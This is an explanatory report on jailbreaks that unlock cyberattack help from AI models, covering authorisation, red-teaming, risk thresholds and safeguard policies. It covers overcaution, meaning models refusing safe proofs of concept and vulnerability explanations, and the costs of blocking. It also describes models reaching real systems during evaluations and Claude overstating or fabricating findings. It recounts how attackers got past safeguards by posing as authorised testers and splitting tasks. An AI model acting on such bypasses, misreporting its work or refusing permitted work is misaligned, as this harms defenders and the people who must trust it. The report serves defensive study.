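# Jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack help from AI models, and how to test dangerous cyber abilities safely

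## What a jailbreak is and why cybersecurity is a hard case

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, the measures meant to keep it from helping with harm. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse certain requests, and they run separate automated systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Many jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next, but a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it until the developer blocks it.

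Cybersecurity is one of the fields in which developers set such limits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone could use to break into or damage a system. An exploit is working code that uses a vulnerability, and writing one is often harder than finding the flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. Zero-days are especially valuable to attackers because targets have no patch to install.

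Almost everything in cybersecurity is dual use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. Defenders, for example, look for the same vulnerabilities as attackers so that they can patch them before attackers exploit them. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026), the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading AI companies, treats this overlap as inherent to using language models in security work.

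### The missing fact is authorisation

Suppose a user pastes in the code behind an online shop's payment page and asks a model to list the code's security flaws, worst first. The shop's owner might ask this as part of a routine review that makes customers safer, but someone who copied the code and plans to rob the shop could send the identical request and use the same correct answer to plan the attack.

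The two users differ in authorisation, meaning whether the owner of the system has agreed to the work. A user can be authorised without owning the system, because companies routinely hire outside specialists to attack their systems and report what they find. These specialists' requests look like an intruder's from beginning to end. They can state that they have permission, but an intruder can make the same claim, and the model cannot check it by inspecting a contract or calling the owner.

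The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says that detecting malicious intent in cybersecurity is "very difficult" and that screening often has to consider who is asking, what sort of target is involved, and whether the help would remove a real obstacle to an attack. Much of that context never appears in the conversation. Dual use also makes it hard to train safety classifiers, the smaller automated systems that judge requests and answers. These learn from examples labelled harmless or malicious, but in cybersecurity two identical texts can need opposite labels.

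Monitoring an account over time provides some of the information that a single request lacks. The Forum gives the example of a user who sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific attack techniques. But an honest researcher closing in on a flaw may do the same, and the Forum lists both users' privacy and the risk of flagging harmless research among the difficulties of such monitoring.

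In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a security model, described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*, that it trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This training should make the model less likely to move from the system under test into someone else's, but it doesn't verify that the person who set the scope had the right to do so.

Some requests are much easier to judge, such as a request to develop ransomware, which is malicious software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for their return. The Forum uses this as its standard example of a request a model should refuse. Defenders need to recognise ransomware and recover from it, but they seldom need a new working version. A developer can therefore refuse nearly everyone who asks for one, without knowing who they are and without hindering defenders much.

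Some requests fall between the payment page and the ransomware, and for these the form of the answer matters. The Forum gives the example of SQL injection, a common attack in which an intruder slips database commands into a website's input fields. A model could give detailed techniques for carrying out the attack, or it could explain how the attack works and how to prevent it. Developers can train a model to prefer the defensive explanation, which serves a student or a website owner well enough. But the owner of the payment page wants to know where the flaws are, and an answer too vague to help a thief wouldn't help the owner either.

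Developers therefore have to allow some misuse or block some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards strict enough to rule out all misuse would badly hamper defenders. Nine months later, as the company prepared to release a much more capable model, its *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the model's extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security and some tasks with no obvious connection to security. Developers differ in how strict they make their safeguards.

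### Two activities that share the name "red-teaming"

Red-teaming comes from military and security practice, where a "red team" plays the enemy so that the defenders can learn. In AI, the term covers two different jobs, and the Forum's report uses it for both. In the chapter on capability assessment, security experts probe a model to find out what attacks it could assist. In the chapter on testing safeguards, experts try to get around the model's blocks.

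Safeguard red-teaming means authorised attempts to get past a model's safeguards so that the developer can close the gaps. OpenAI described one version in December 2025, in which outside specialists try to bypass all of its defences end to end, as a determined and well-resourced adversary would. The Forum advises testing the system as customers will use it, because safeguards that perform well separately can still leave gaps when combined. The results measure how well the safeguards hold. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, for example, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

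A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, often with its safeguards switched off, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched safeguards off for its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It cautions that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment, where safeguards are active. If a model breaks into a simulated network in a test like this, that is not evidence that a member of the public could get it to do the same.

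The two measurements are still complementary. A capability evaluation indicates how much harm a successful jailbreak could unlock, and safeguard red-teaming indicates how hard such a jailbreak is to find. The Forum's members often test a model before adding safety measures, to find its maximum ability; after adding them, to see how much they help; and again close to release, because late training can change the model.

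Each activity also produces something dangerous, which determines the precautions it needs. Successful safeguard red-teaming produces a working jailbreak for a product that many people may already be using. The main risk is that the method spreads before the developer can respond. Testers therefore need the developer's permission and a private way to report what they find, and they need to be careful about what they publish. The developer needs to act on the reports and check that old jailbreaks stay fixed. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing on its new models and keeps a rapid-response team on call around the clock for new findings.

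In a capability evaluation, the danger comes from what the model itself does. Testers give a skilled system attack tools, remove its safeguards and instruct it to break into something, so they have to make sure it can reach only the targets they built. But Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

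Even a well-contained test can reveal new flaws in real software. While OpenAI was testing GPT-6 Astra on known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, the model discovered and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's maintainers don't yet know about. OpenAI then began disclosing them to the maintainers. Evaluators who work with real software need a plan for handling such discoveries before they start.

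### The risk thresholds developers use

Developers tie the strength of their safeguards to thresholds, which they set out in published policies called frontier AI frameworks. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which the company promises to test further, add protections, or hold a model back. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers voluntarily committed to managing the most serious risks of advanced models and explaining publicly how they would do it. The companies write their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves when a model has crossed one.

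The Forum describes several ways to draw such a line. A limit on the computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always mean more danger. A limit on the likelihood or severity of harm addresses risk directly, but nobody can yet estimate that risk reliably. Most companies use capability thresholds, which specify what a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards. Meta instead specifies outcomes, such as the fully automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network.

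| Developer | What its cyber threshold describes, as the Frontier Model Forum reports it |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help, beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled person discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
| Anthropic | Significantly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
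| Meta | Automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network; automated exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software; widespread economic damage through fraud |
| Microsoft | Four levels, from gathering public information ("Low") to helping a novice exploit major vulnerabilities or an expert attack hardened targets in new ways ("Critical") |
| OpenAI | Two levels discussed here, "High" and "Critical" |

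OpenAI's definitions deserve a closer look, because the company has now applied both to released models. They use the word "hardened" for systems whose owners have deliberately strengthened them against attack. Under its Preparedness Framework, the name of OpenAI's policy, a model can qualify for either level in two ways:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations at scale. It might do so by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.
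- **Critical:** the model can find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened critical systems in the real world and without human intervention. Alternatively, it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete attacks on hardened targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are closer than their names suggest. When OpenAI described "High" more plainly in December 2025, it already included working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. "Critical" differs mainly in that the model must succeed against many systems without human guidance. Neither definition gives a number for "many", so the rating still depends on judgement.

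A model rated Critical needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI requires these safeguards to protect against both malicious users and harmful actions that the model takes without authorisation. The company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release while it strengthened these protections.

The Frontier Model Forum finds two recurring concerns in the companies' frameworks. One is that a model could enable people with little expertise to conduct sophisticated attacks. The other is that a model could carry out an attack from start to finish with no human involved, so human working hours and attention would no longer limit attacks. Nearly every company also treats discovering zero-day exploits as a major marker, and several specify that the targets must be well defended.

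The agreement is looser than it sounds. Several thresholds depend on whether a model's help is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum acknowledges that companies must decide for themselves how much help is too much. It also finds little consensus on best practice in security, which some thresholds use as a standard. The frameworks concentrate on beginners and generally leave out the expert, well-funded groups that could do the most damage, perhaps because such groups gain less from the help. It is also unclear whether a small advantage for thousands of novices should count as much as a large advantage for a single attacker.

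A single test score also can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. The Forum recommends weighing several kinds of evidence. In particular, it recommends asking whether the model is much better than existing tools at certain hard parts of an attack, such as planning it, finding a zero-day, writing complex malicious software and gaining deeper access inside a network. The Forum does not know which combination of results would be enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

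### How quickly models have crossed the thresholds

OpenAI's models passed through these levels in less than a year. In December 2025, the company reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In these hacking puzzles, the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They are an imperfect guide to real attacks because the goal is explicit and published solutions may be in the training data. OpenAI still began planning as though each new model might reach High, and in February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High.

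In August 2026, OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High but could not rule out Critical for the model it was preparing. It released that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September as its first at the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also reports a large advance over GPT-5.6 Sol. In one set of tests, success on the hard tasks rose from 17% to 39%, though neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

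OpenAI rates both of its November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical in the GPT-6.2 system card, its published safety documentation (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On 1 December, AISI backed that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra. With its safeguards off, the model had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts.

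## What attackers have done with AI models and what a jailbreak adds

Attackers were using AI models well before OpenAI rated one of them Critical. No single organisation sees all of that use. A developer can read the requests sent to its own model but often can't tell what the user did with the answers. A security firm investigating a break-in may not learn which model, if any, the intruder used.

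*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) has the widest count. It is a public dataset of published reports in which someone states or credibly suspects that attackers used AI. By 17 November 2026 it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, including 177 from 2026. It covers frauds that use cloned voices and faked video calls as well as hacking. In most cases AI only assisted a human, but the cases in which AI carried out part of the attack itself rose from 13 of 80 in 2025 to 79 of 177 in 2026. The compilers warn that they count what people noticed and wrote up, so growing interest in the subject may explain some of the rise.

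Governments have also started to confirm cases. In November 2026, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents, models that carry out many steps on their own. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026).

### What Anthropic found in its own records

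In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its model, Claude, to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write software and run commands, to ordinary open-source hacking tools. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from surveying a network to attacking it. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins.

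The operators got Claude to cooperate by posing as employees of legitimate security firms doing defensive tests and by splitting the work into pieces that each looked harmless. Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity, and over the next ten days the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, although models have improved a great deal since. The company inferred Claude's share of the work from the pace and volume of requests. It could see only activity that passed through Claude, so the true share would be lower if the group also did work by hand or with another model.

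*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture of what attackers do than a single campaign can. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorts 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods from first reconnaissance to final damage.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare attacks. About 67% used it to develop malicious software, and nearly 65% used it to hide code or files from security tools. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. These 54 accounts had a clearly higher average risk score than the rest.

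The researchers devised that score themselves, on a scale from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect how much the model could help with the requested harm and how easily the attacker could automate it, and the last 30 reflect actual or potential consequences. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but they also saw more low- and mid-skilled users asking for help operating inside networks they had already entered.

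The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, although it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model link the stages of an attack. A safeguard that only counts suspicious techniques would therefore have missed what made this group dangerous.

The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. Claude graded the attackers' skill, and Anthropic's safety classifiers supplied part of the score. The score doesn't account for other tools the attackers could have used, so a high score does not show how much harm Anthropic would have prevented by blocking them.

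### What attackers' own logs show

Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep logs of a user's prompts on the user's own computer. Some attackers accidentally exposed their logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published its analysis of these logs in August 2026.

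Most of the attackers got past the safeguards by claiming to have permission. Talos saw this across models and platforms and found no sophisticated attempts to encode or disguise requests. A false claim of permission still counts as a jailbreak when it works, but making one takes no expertise.

The models refused some requests. One asked for proof of authorisation before it would test a company's systems, and another would not run an exploit against a live website. But refusals often came too late or made little difference. One attacker was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that would send the traffic. The model began to object only after it had written the basic tool. Another attacker was refused and switched to an "uncensored" model, which did the work without objecting. The resulting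 agent copied an application's database, which held records of more than 1,300 users.

Talos's evidence overrepresents careless attackers, because careful ones don't leave their logs in public. It consists of case studies, so it can't show what proportion of malicious requests the models refused. Talos also couldn't always tell whether a user was malicious. One well-organised user appeared to be a legitimate researcher looking for flaws through a company's bug bounty programme. Others described similar work but behaved more suspiciously.

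Training models to spot encoded or disguised requests would have stopped few of these attackers. Developers would do better to give unsupported claims of permission little weight when the task is dangerous, and to check the user's identity and purpose outside the conversation. They also need to judge a user's activity as a whole, since several attackers, including the espionage group, kept their larger purpose out of any single request. These checks have to happen before the model produces anything usable. They also burden honest users. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who research vulnerabilities for a living.

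Identity checks can fail as well. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes a politically motivated hacker who worked for a month using only stolen access keys, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. Even if a developer vets its customers carefully, it has to notice a change in an account's behaviour to catch an intruder like this.

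We also can't tell from the Talos logs how well the strictest safeguards work. In the September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and it says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce harmful cyber work. That is encouraging, but the company can report only the misuse it detects.

### How to judge what a jailbreak adds

A jailbreak matters to the extent that it gives attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere. This capability gain, or uplift, is what an attacker can do with the model beyond what existing tools allow, and it is now one of the criteria for rating a jailbreak's severity. To estimate it, an evaluator would compare what an attacker achieves using the unlocked model with what the same attacker achieves using the best substitute. That substitute might be a conventional hacking tool, a weaker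 model, or an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter).

A jailbreak that gets a model to write a program listing the machines on a network adds close to zero capability, even if it defeated every safeguard, because free tools already do this. The gain is large if the same jailbreak produces working exploits for a popular browser and no available substitute can write them.

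The comparison should include time, cost and reliability as well as whether the attacker could do the task at all. The espionage group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source tools. Claude mainly contributed by operating them against several targets at once, faster than any human team could.

In its September report, Anthropic defines uplift as the harm attackers cause with AI beyond what they would cause without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. This is a reasonable measure of AI's overall effect, but it overstates what a jailbreak adds whenever another model would have done the same work.

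None of these misuse studies tested how the same attackers would have done with a different model. The closest case is the attacker in the Talos logs who spent a lot of time trying to persuade one model, then switched to an uncensored model and made quick progress. For this task, a successful jailbreak of the first model would mostly have saved time.

The hackers in Talos's study mostly used closed models, which run on their developers' systems, even though they could have downloaded other models. This suggests that they found closed models better or more convenient, though Talos collected its logs largely from tools built around closed models.

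### Open-weight models as a substitute

Open-weight models are an important point of comparison because their developers can't enforce most safeguards after release. Monitoring, safety classifiers and account bans all require control over access to the model. Someone who downloads a model can run it on a private computer, where the developer can't see or block how it is used.

A downloaded model may still refuse requests because its developer trained it to. But that training is stored in the model's parameters, which the user can change, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes it as often easy to reverse. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made the same point when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. People who host the model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well those safeguards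 resist jailbreak prompts. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies or repair their safeguards later, but it can remove attack material from the training data before training, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock.

*Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that an agent attacked a European telecoms company for two weeks using a jailbroken model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The security group Malbear Labs uncovered the operation.

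AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models that were four months older on short tasks that test particular skills, and nearly seven months older on a simulated network. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. A long run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with closed models that performed about as well.

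The closed models in that comparison were from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. AISI does not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps as quickly.

AISI and CAISI then jointly tested a stronger open-weight model, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, before the parameters were due, and the agencies updated it in August.

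The ExploitBench test gives a model known vulnerabilities in Chrome's V8 component and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models achieved it for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

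The other test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. It has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack route that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. Kimi K3 finished the whole route in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models in earlier testing had finished it in six and seven out of ten.

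Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this work. For the closed US models, the evaluators switched off the protections used in the public versions. The difference in results is therefore a rough upper estimate of what jailbreaking the best closed models could have added in July 2026 for an attacker who already had Kimi K3. The attacker would have gained many more complete exploits and much more reliable attacks on networks. An actual jailbreak would probably have added less, because it might have worked only for some tasks, and the developer could have banned the account partway through.

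UK AISI and CAISI call their findings preliminary and ran only a small set of tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, and models faced no consequences for setting off alarms. The designers had built in a route through the network, and the evaluators gave the models initial access. The result is evidence that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once inside, but it doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended company.

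TechInformed reported that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's parameters, so attackers can run it themselves as a substitute for a closed model. Closed models have also advanced since July, and GPT-6.2 Astra can now reliably solve a much harder simulated network. If open-weight models keep following some months behind, the benefit of jailbreaking a leading closed model is partly that attackers get its abilities sooner. AISI regards the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and such a jailbreak would shorten that time.

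Open-weight models also help defenders. Clem Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent many more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic who considers this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Whoever is right about future releases, attackers without a jailbreak can already do at least what the available models allow.

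### Faster experts or more attackers

People who study misuse disagree about who gains most from an unlocked model. One view is that it mainly speeds up attackers who are already skilled, and Talos's logs support this. Skilled users built sophisticated attack platforms and set up systems for finding zero-days, while beginners produced tools that technically worked but couldn't repair or improve them.

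An expert can use AI to keep a difficult search running around the clock. Anthropic found a Chinese-speaking group that used Claude to look for flaws in network equipment, and one of the group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive operations.

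The other view is that AI brings serious attacks within reach of many more people. In the September report, Anthropic argues that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. The hacker with the stolen keys in that report, apparently working alone, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14 of them. The hacker took records of party donors and members and built a search service for exposing people linked to a political movement.

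Guru and colleagues offer statistical support for this view. Across their 832 accounts, technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. On a simple reading, differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in that score.

This conflicts with Talos's findings less than it seems to. Guru and colleagues scored what attackers asked for, how much the model could help and how serious the consequences were or might have been. Talos looked more closely at how well the finished tools worked. An expert may get much more out of a model's answer than a beginner who asks for equally dangerous help.

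Anthropic's cases are good evidence that one person can now do work that used to need a team, but they are weaker evidence of how much that person already knew. Other investigators have also seen AI save labour. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving from simple prompting to groups of autonomous agents. According to CyberInsider, one criminal in Google's research used such agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. Google's evidence comes from break-ins it investigated, groups it tracks and activity it detected on its own platforms, so it too includes only attackers who were noticed.

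Attackers with modest skills can still do damage when each attempt takes little effort. Talos described a French-speaking operator who used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing login details. Talos rated the operator a novice-to-intermediate programmer, and the system had faulty detection logic and features that did not work as advertised. The operator still aimed it at 9,180 machines and collected data from 54 of them.

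## Which cybersecurity requests are blocked, and the cost to defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on which cybersecurity requests their models should answer. Anthropic's rules are more detailed and cover Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Only a small group of trusted partners can use Mythos 5, but anyone can use Fable 5, so Anthropic relies on safeguards to keep the model's hacking abilities from the public.

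After restoring access to Fable 5 in July following a suspension, Anthropic listed four categories of request that its safety classifiers should tell apart:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware; hiding malicious software from antivirus tools; sending stolen data out of a network | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses; writing exploits; spreading from one machine to others in a network | Block it until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
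| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public; finding vulnerabilities that other models can also find; testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs after an attack; taking malicious software apart to see how it works | Allow it; any blocks are probably mistakes |

The prohibited tasks help attackers far more than defenders, though defenders use some of them too. A company's security team might try to get past its own antivirus tools, for example, or copy test data out of the network to see whether anyone notices. Anthropic blocks these tasks anyway because they can do a lot of harm and often appear in real attacks.

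The high-risk category covers much of security professionals' daily work, including bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Fable 5's classifiers can't check a user's identity or authorisation, so they should block professionals as well as intruders.

People use the low-risk tasks more for defence than for attack, and the benign tasks offer almost no opportunity for abuse. Some harmful requests fall outside all four categories, such as certain kinds of fraud, which Anthropic handles with separate classifiers. Anthropic considers only some of the topics on its out-of-scope list harmful.

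### Why finding vulnerabilities falls into two categories

Anthropic treats a search for vulnerabilities as low risk if other widely available models could find the same flaws, because an attacker wouldn't need Fable 5 and refusing the request would mostly delay the repair. The risk is high when those models couldn't find the flaws, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would gain something new. Anthropic therefore tries to block searches for very complex vulnerabilities, which usually only top experts can find.

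Anthropic allows some vulnerability finding because defenders depend on it. Security professionals have long held that finding flaws and reporting them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers, and the US government takes a similar view. But attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or by studying what a patch repairs. Anthropic therefore blocks automatic exploit generation even where it allows the search for flaws.

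This rule is sensible but hard to apply. A programmer who asks for a code review usually doesn't know what flaws the code contains, so the request is little help in predicting how difficult they will be to find. The boundary should also move whenever other models improve. A search that only Fable 5 could do in July might be possible with an open-weight model by December, and blocking it would then protect much less.

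### Where OpenAI draws its line

OpenAI pays more attention to how much work the model does on its own. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) allows cybersecurity education, debugging, automating a company's security operations, and human-led searches for vulnerabilities in code. It prohibits developing advanced malware and spreading it indiscriminately. OpenAI also considers long, automated vulnerability research too risky for general access, along with attacks that chain several exploits against other people's live systems.

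OpenAI expects serious attackers to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. A single answer about one function in a program helps them little, but an agent that searches for days could find several flaws and develop ways to exploit them. OpenAI also wants to stop small groups with moderate skills from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets.

OpenAI and Anthropic would probably both block an agent that spends a week trying to break into a bank. They could disagree about an engineer who uses a model to help find flaws in a difficult piece of code. OpenAI's policy allows this because a person is leading the search, while Anthropic's classifiers should block it if other models would miss the flaw.

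OpenAI says the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its earlier models, and can also get in the way of harmless users. OpenAI lets people in ChatGPT and Codex retry a blocked request on a less capable model. Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A blocked user can therefore still get a weaker answer, although the older model has its own safeguards.

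### What changed in late 2026

OpenAI updated its policy for GPT-6 Astra in September to better account for models that act on their own. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the general version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, which are small programs or inputs that show a flaw is real.

This changed little for ordinary users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under its standard safeguards, compared with 5% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On red-teaming tasks, Astra completed 7.4% and Sol 8%. Under the settings for vetted defenders, Astra completed 92% of the proof-of-concept requests, so the standard safeguards account for nearly all of its failures on those requests.

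The clearer change is a stricter setting for accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk, under which Astra refuses most of the dual-use work it would otherwise allow. But OpenAI released the less capable GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna later in September with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

Anthropic said in July that it might change its classifiers in response to feedback and experience, and might add or remove prohibited tasks. The July list therefore describes the rules for Fable 5 at that time, and Anthropic's later models may follow different ones.

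### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, a practice it calls a safety margin. A request gets through only if it looks very clearly safe, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A wider margin catches more dangerous requests that look almost harmless, but it also stops more honest users.

The margin also limits the damage from some jailbreaks. A jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the boundary will probably unlock something Anthropic blocked as a precaution, such as routine defensive work. An attacker needs a stronger jailbreak to reach the tasks Anthropic most wants to block.

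Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger margin than any earlier model. It expected the extra blocks to frustrate users but accepted them so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. This tradeoff suits people who use Fable 5 to write reports or analyse sales figures. Security workers are more likely to be blocked, because their ordinary requests look most like an attacker's.

The safeguards also affect programmers outside security. Before restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic added a classifier to stop a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

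A hypothetical example shows why even an accurate classifier can block mostly honest people. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. The classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- It blocks 950 malicious requests and misses 50.
- It also blocks 19,980 harmless requests, which is 2% of 999,000.
- Of its 20,930 blocks, only 950 are correct, or about 4.5%.

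So fewer than 1 in 20 blocks are correct, even though the classifier is right about 98% of the time. There are so many more harmless requests than malicious ones that a small error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the blocks.

Suppose the developer widens the safety margin, so that the classifier catches 99% of malicious requests but flags 5% of harmless ones. The classifier then stops 40 more malicious requests and blocks 29,970 more harmless ones, or about 750 for each extra malicious request. That could be worthwhile if one of the 40 would have led to an attack on a hospital network, but not if all 40 users could get the same help from a downloaded model.

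The share of blocks that are correct also depends on who is asking. If one request in ten were malicious, about 84% of the original classifier's blocks would be correct. This is a good reason to apply stricter rules to accounts that already look suspicious, as OpenAI does with Astra, rather than to everyone.

### How often models refuse safe requests

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well ten models separate safe cybersecurity requests from risky ones. It used 430 known vulnerabilities from real software and hacking exercises, with three requests about each: to find and explain a flaw in the code, to provide a proof of concept, and to provide a working exploit.

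One old flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, is a mistake in how the software handles errors. An explanation describes that mistake, a proof of concept uses it to crash PHP, and an exploit uses it to give the attacker control of the server.

The researchers counted every explanation as safe and every exploit as risky. Proofs of concept were harder to classify because some only crash a program and others are nearly complete attacks. Three security experts rated each one from 1 to 4, with higher ratings for those that left an attacker less work to do. The main analysis treated the 157 proofs of concept rated 1 or 2 as safe and the 273 rated 3 or 4 as risky.

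The researchers checked the ratings by giving two models finished proofs of concept and asking them to build exploits. One DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with the level 4 examples, compared with 15 of 27 without them. The benefit was much smaller at the lower levels. These results are good evidence that the ratings measure something useful to an attacker.

No model separated the safe proofs of concept from the risky ones well:

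| Model | Refused lower-risk proofs of concept | Refused higher-risk proofs of concept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% |
| GLM 5.3, MiMo V2.6 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | Almost none | Almost none |

The five strictest models also refused every request for an exploit. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of the 430 requests to find and explain a flaw, but it refused every other request. Opus 5.5 was much stricter and answered 37.6% of all the safe requests. Since it refused every request for a proof of concept, it must have refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw.

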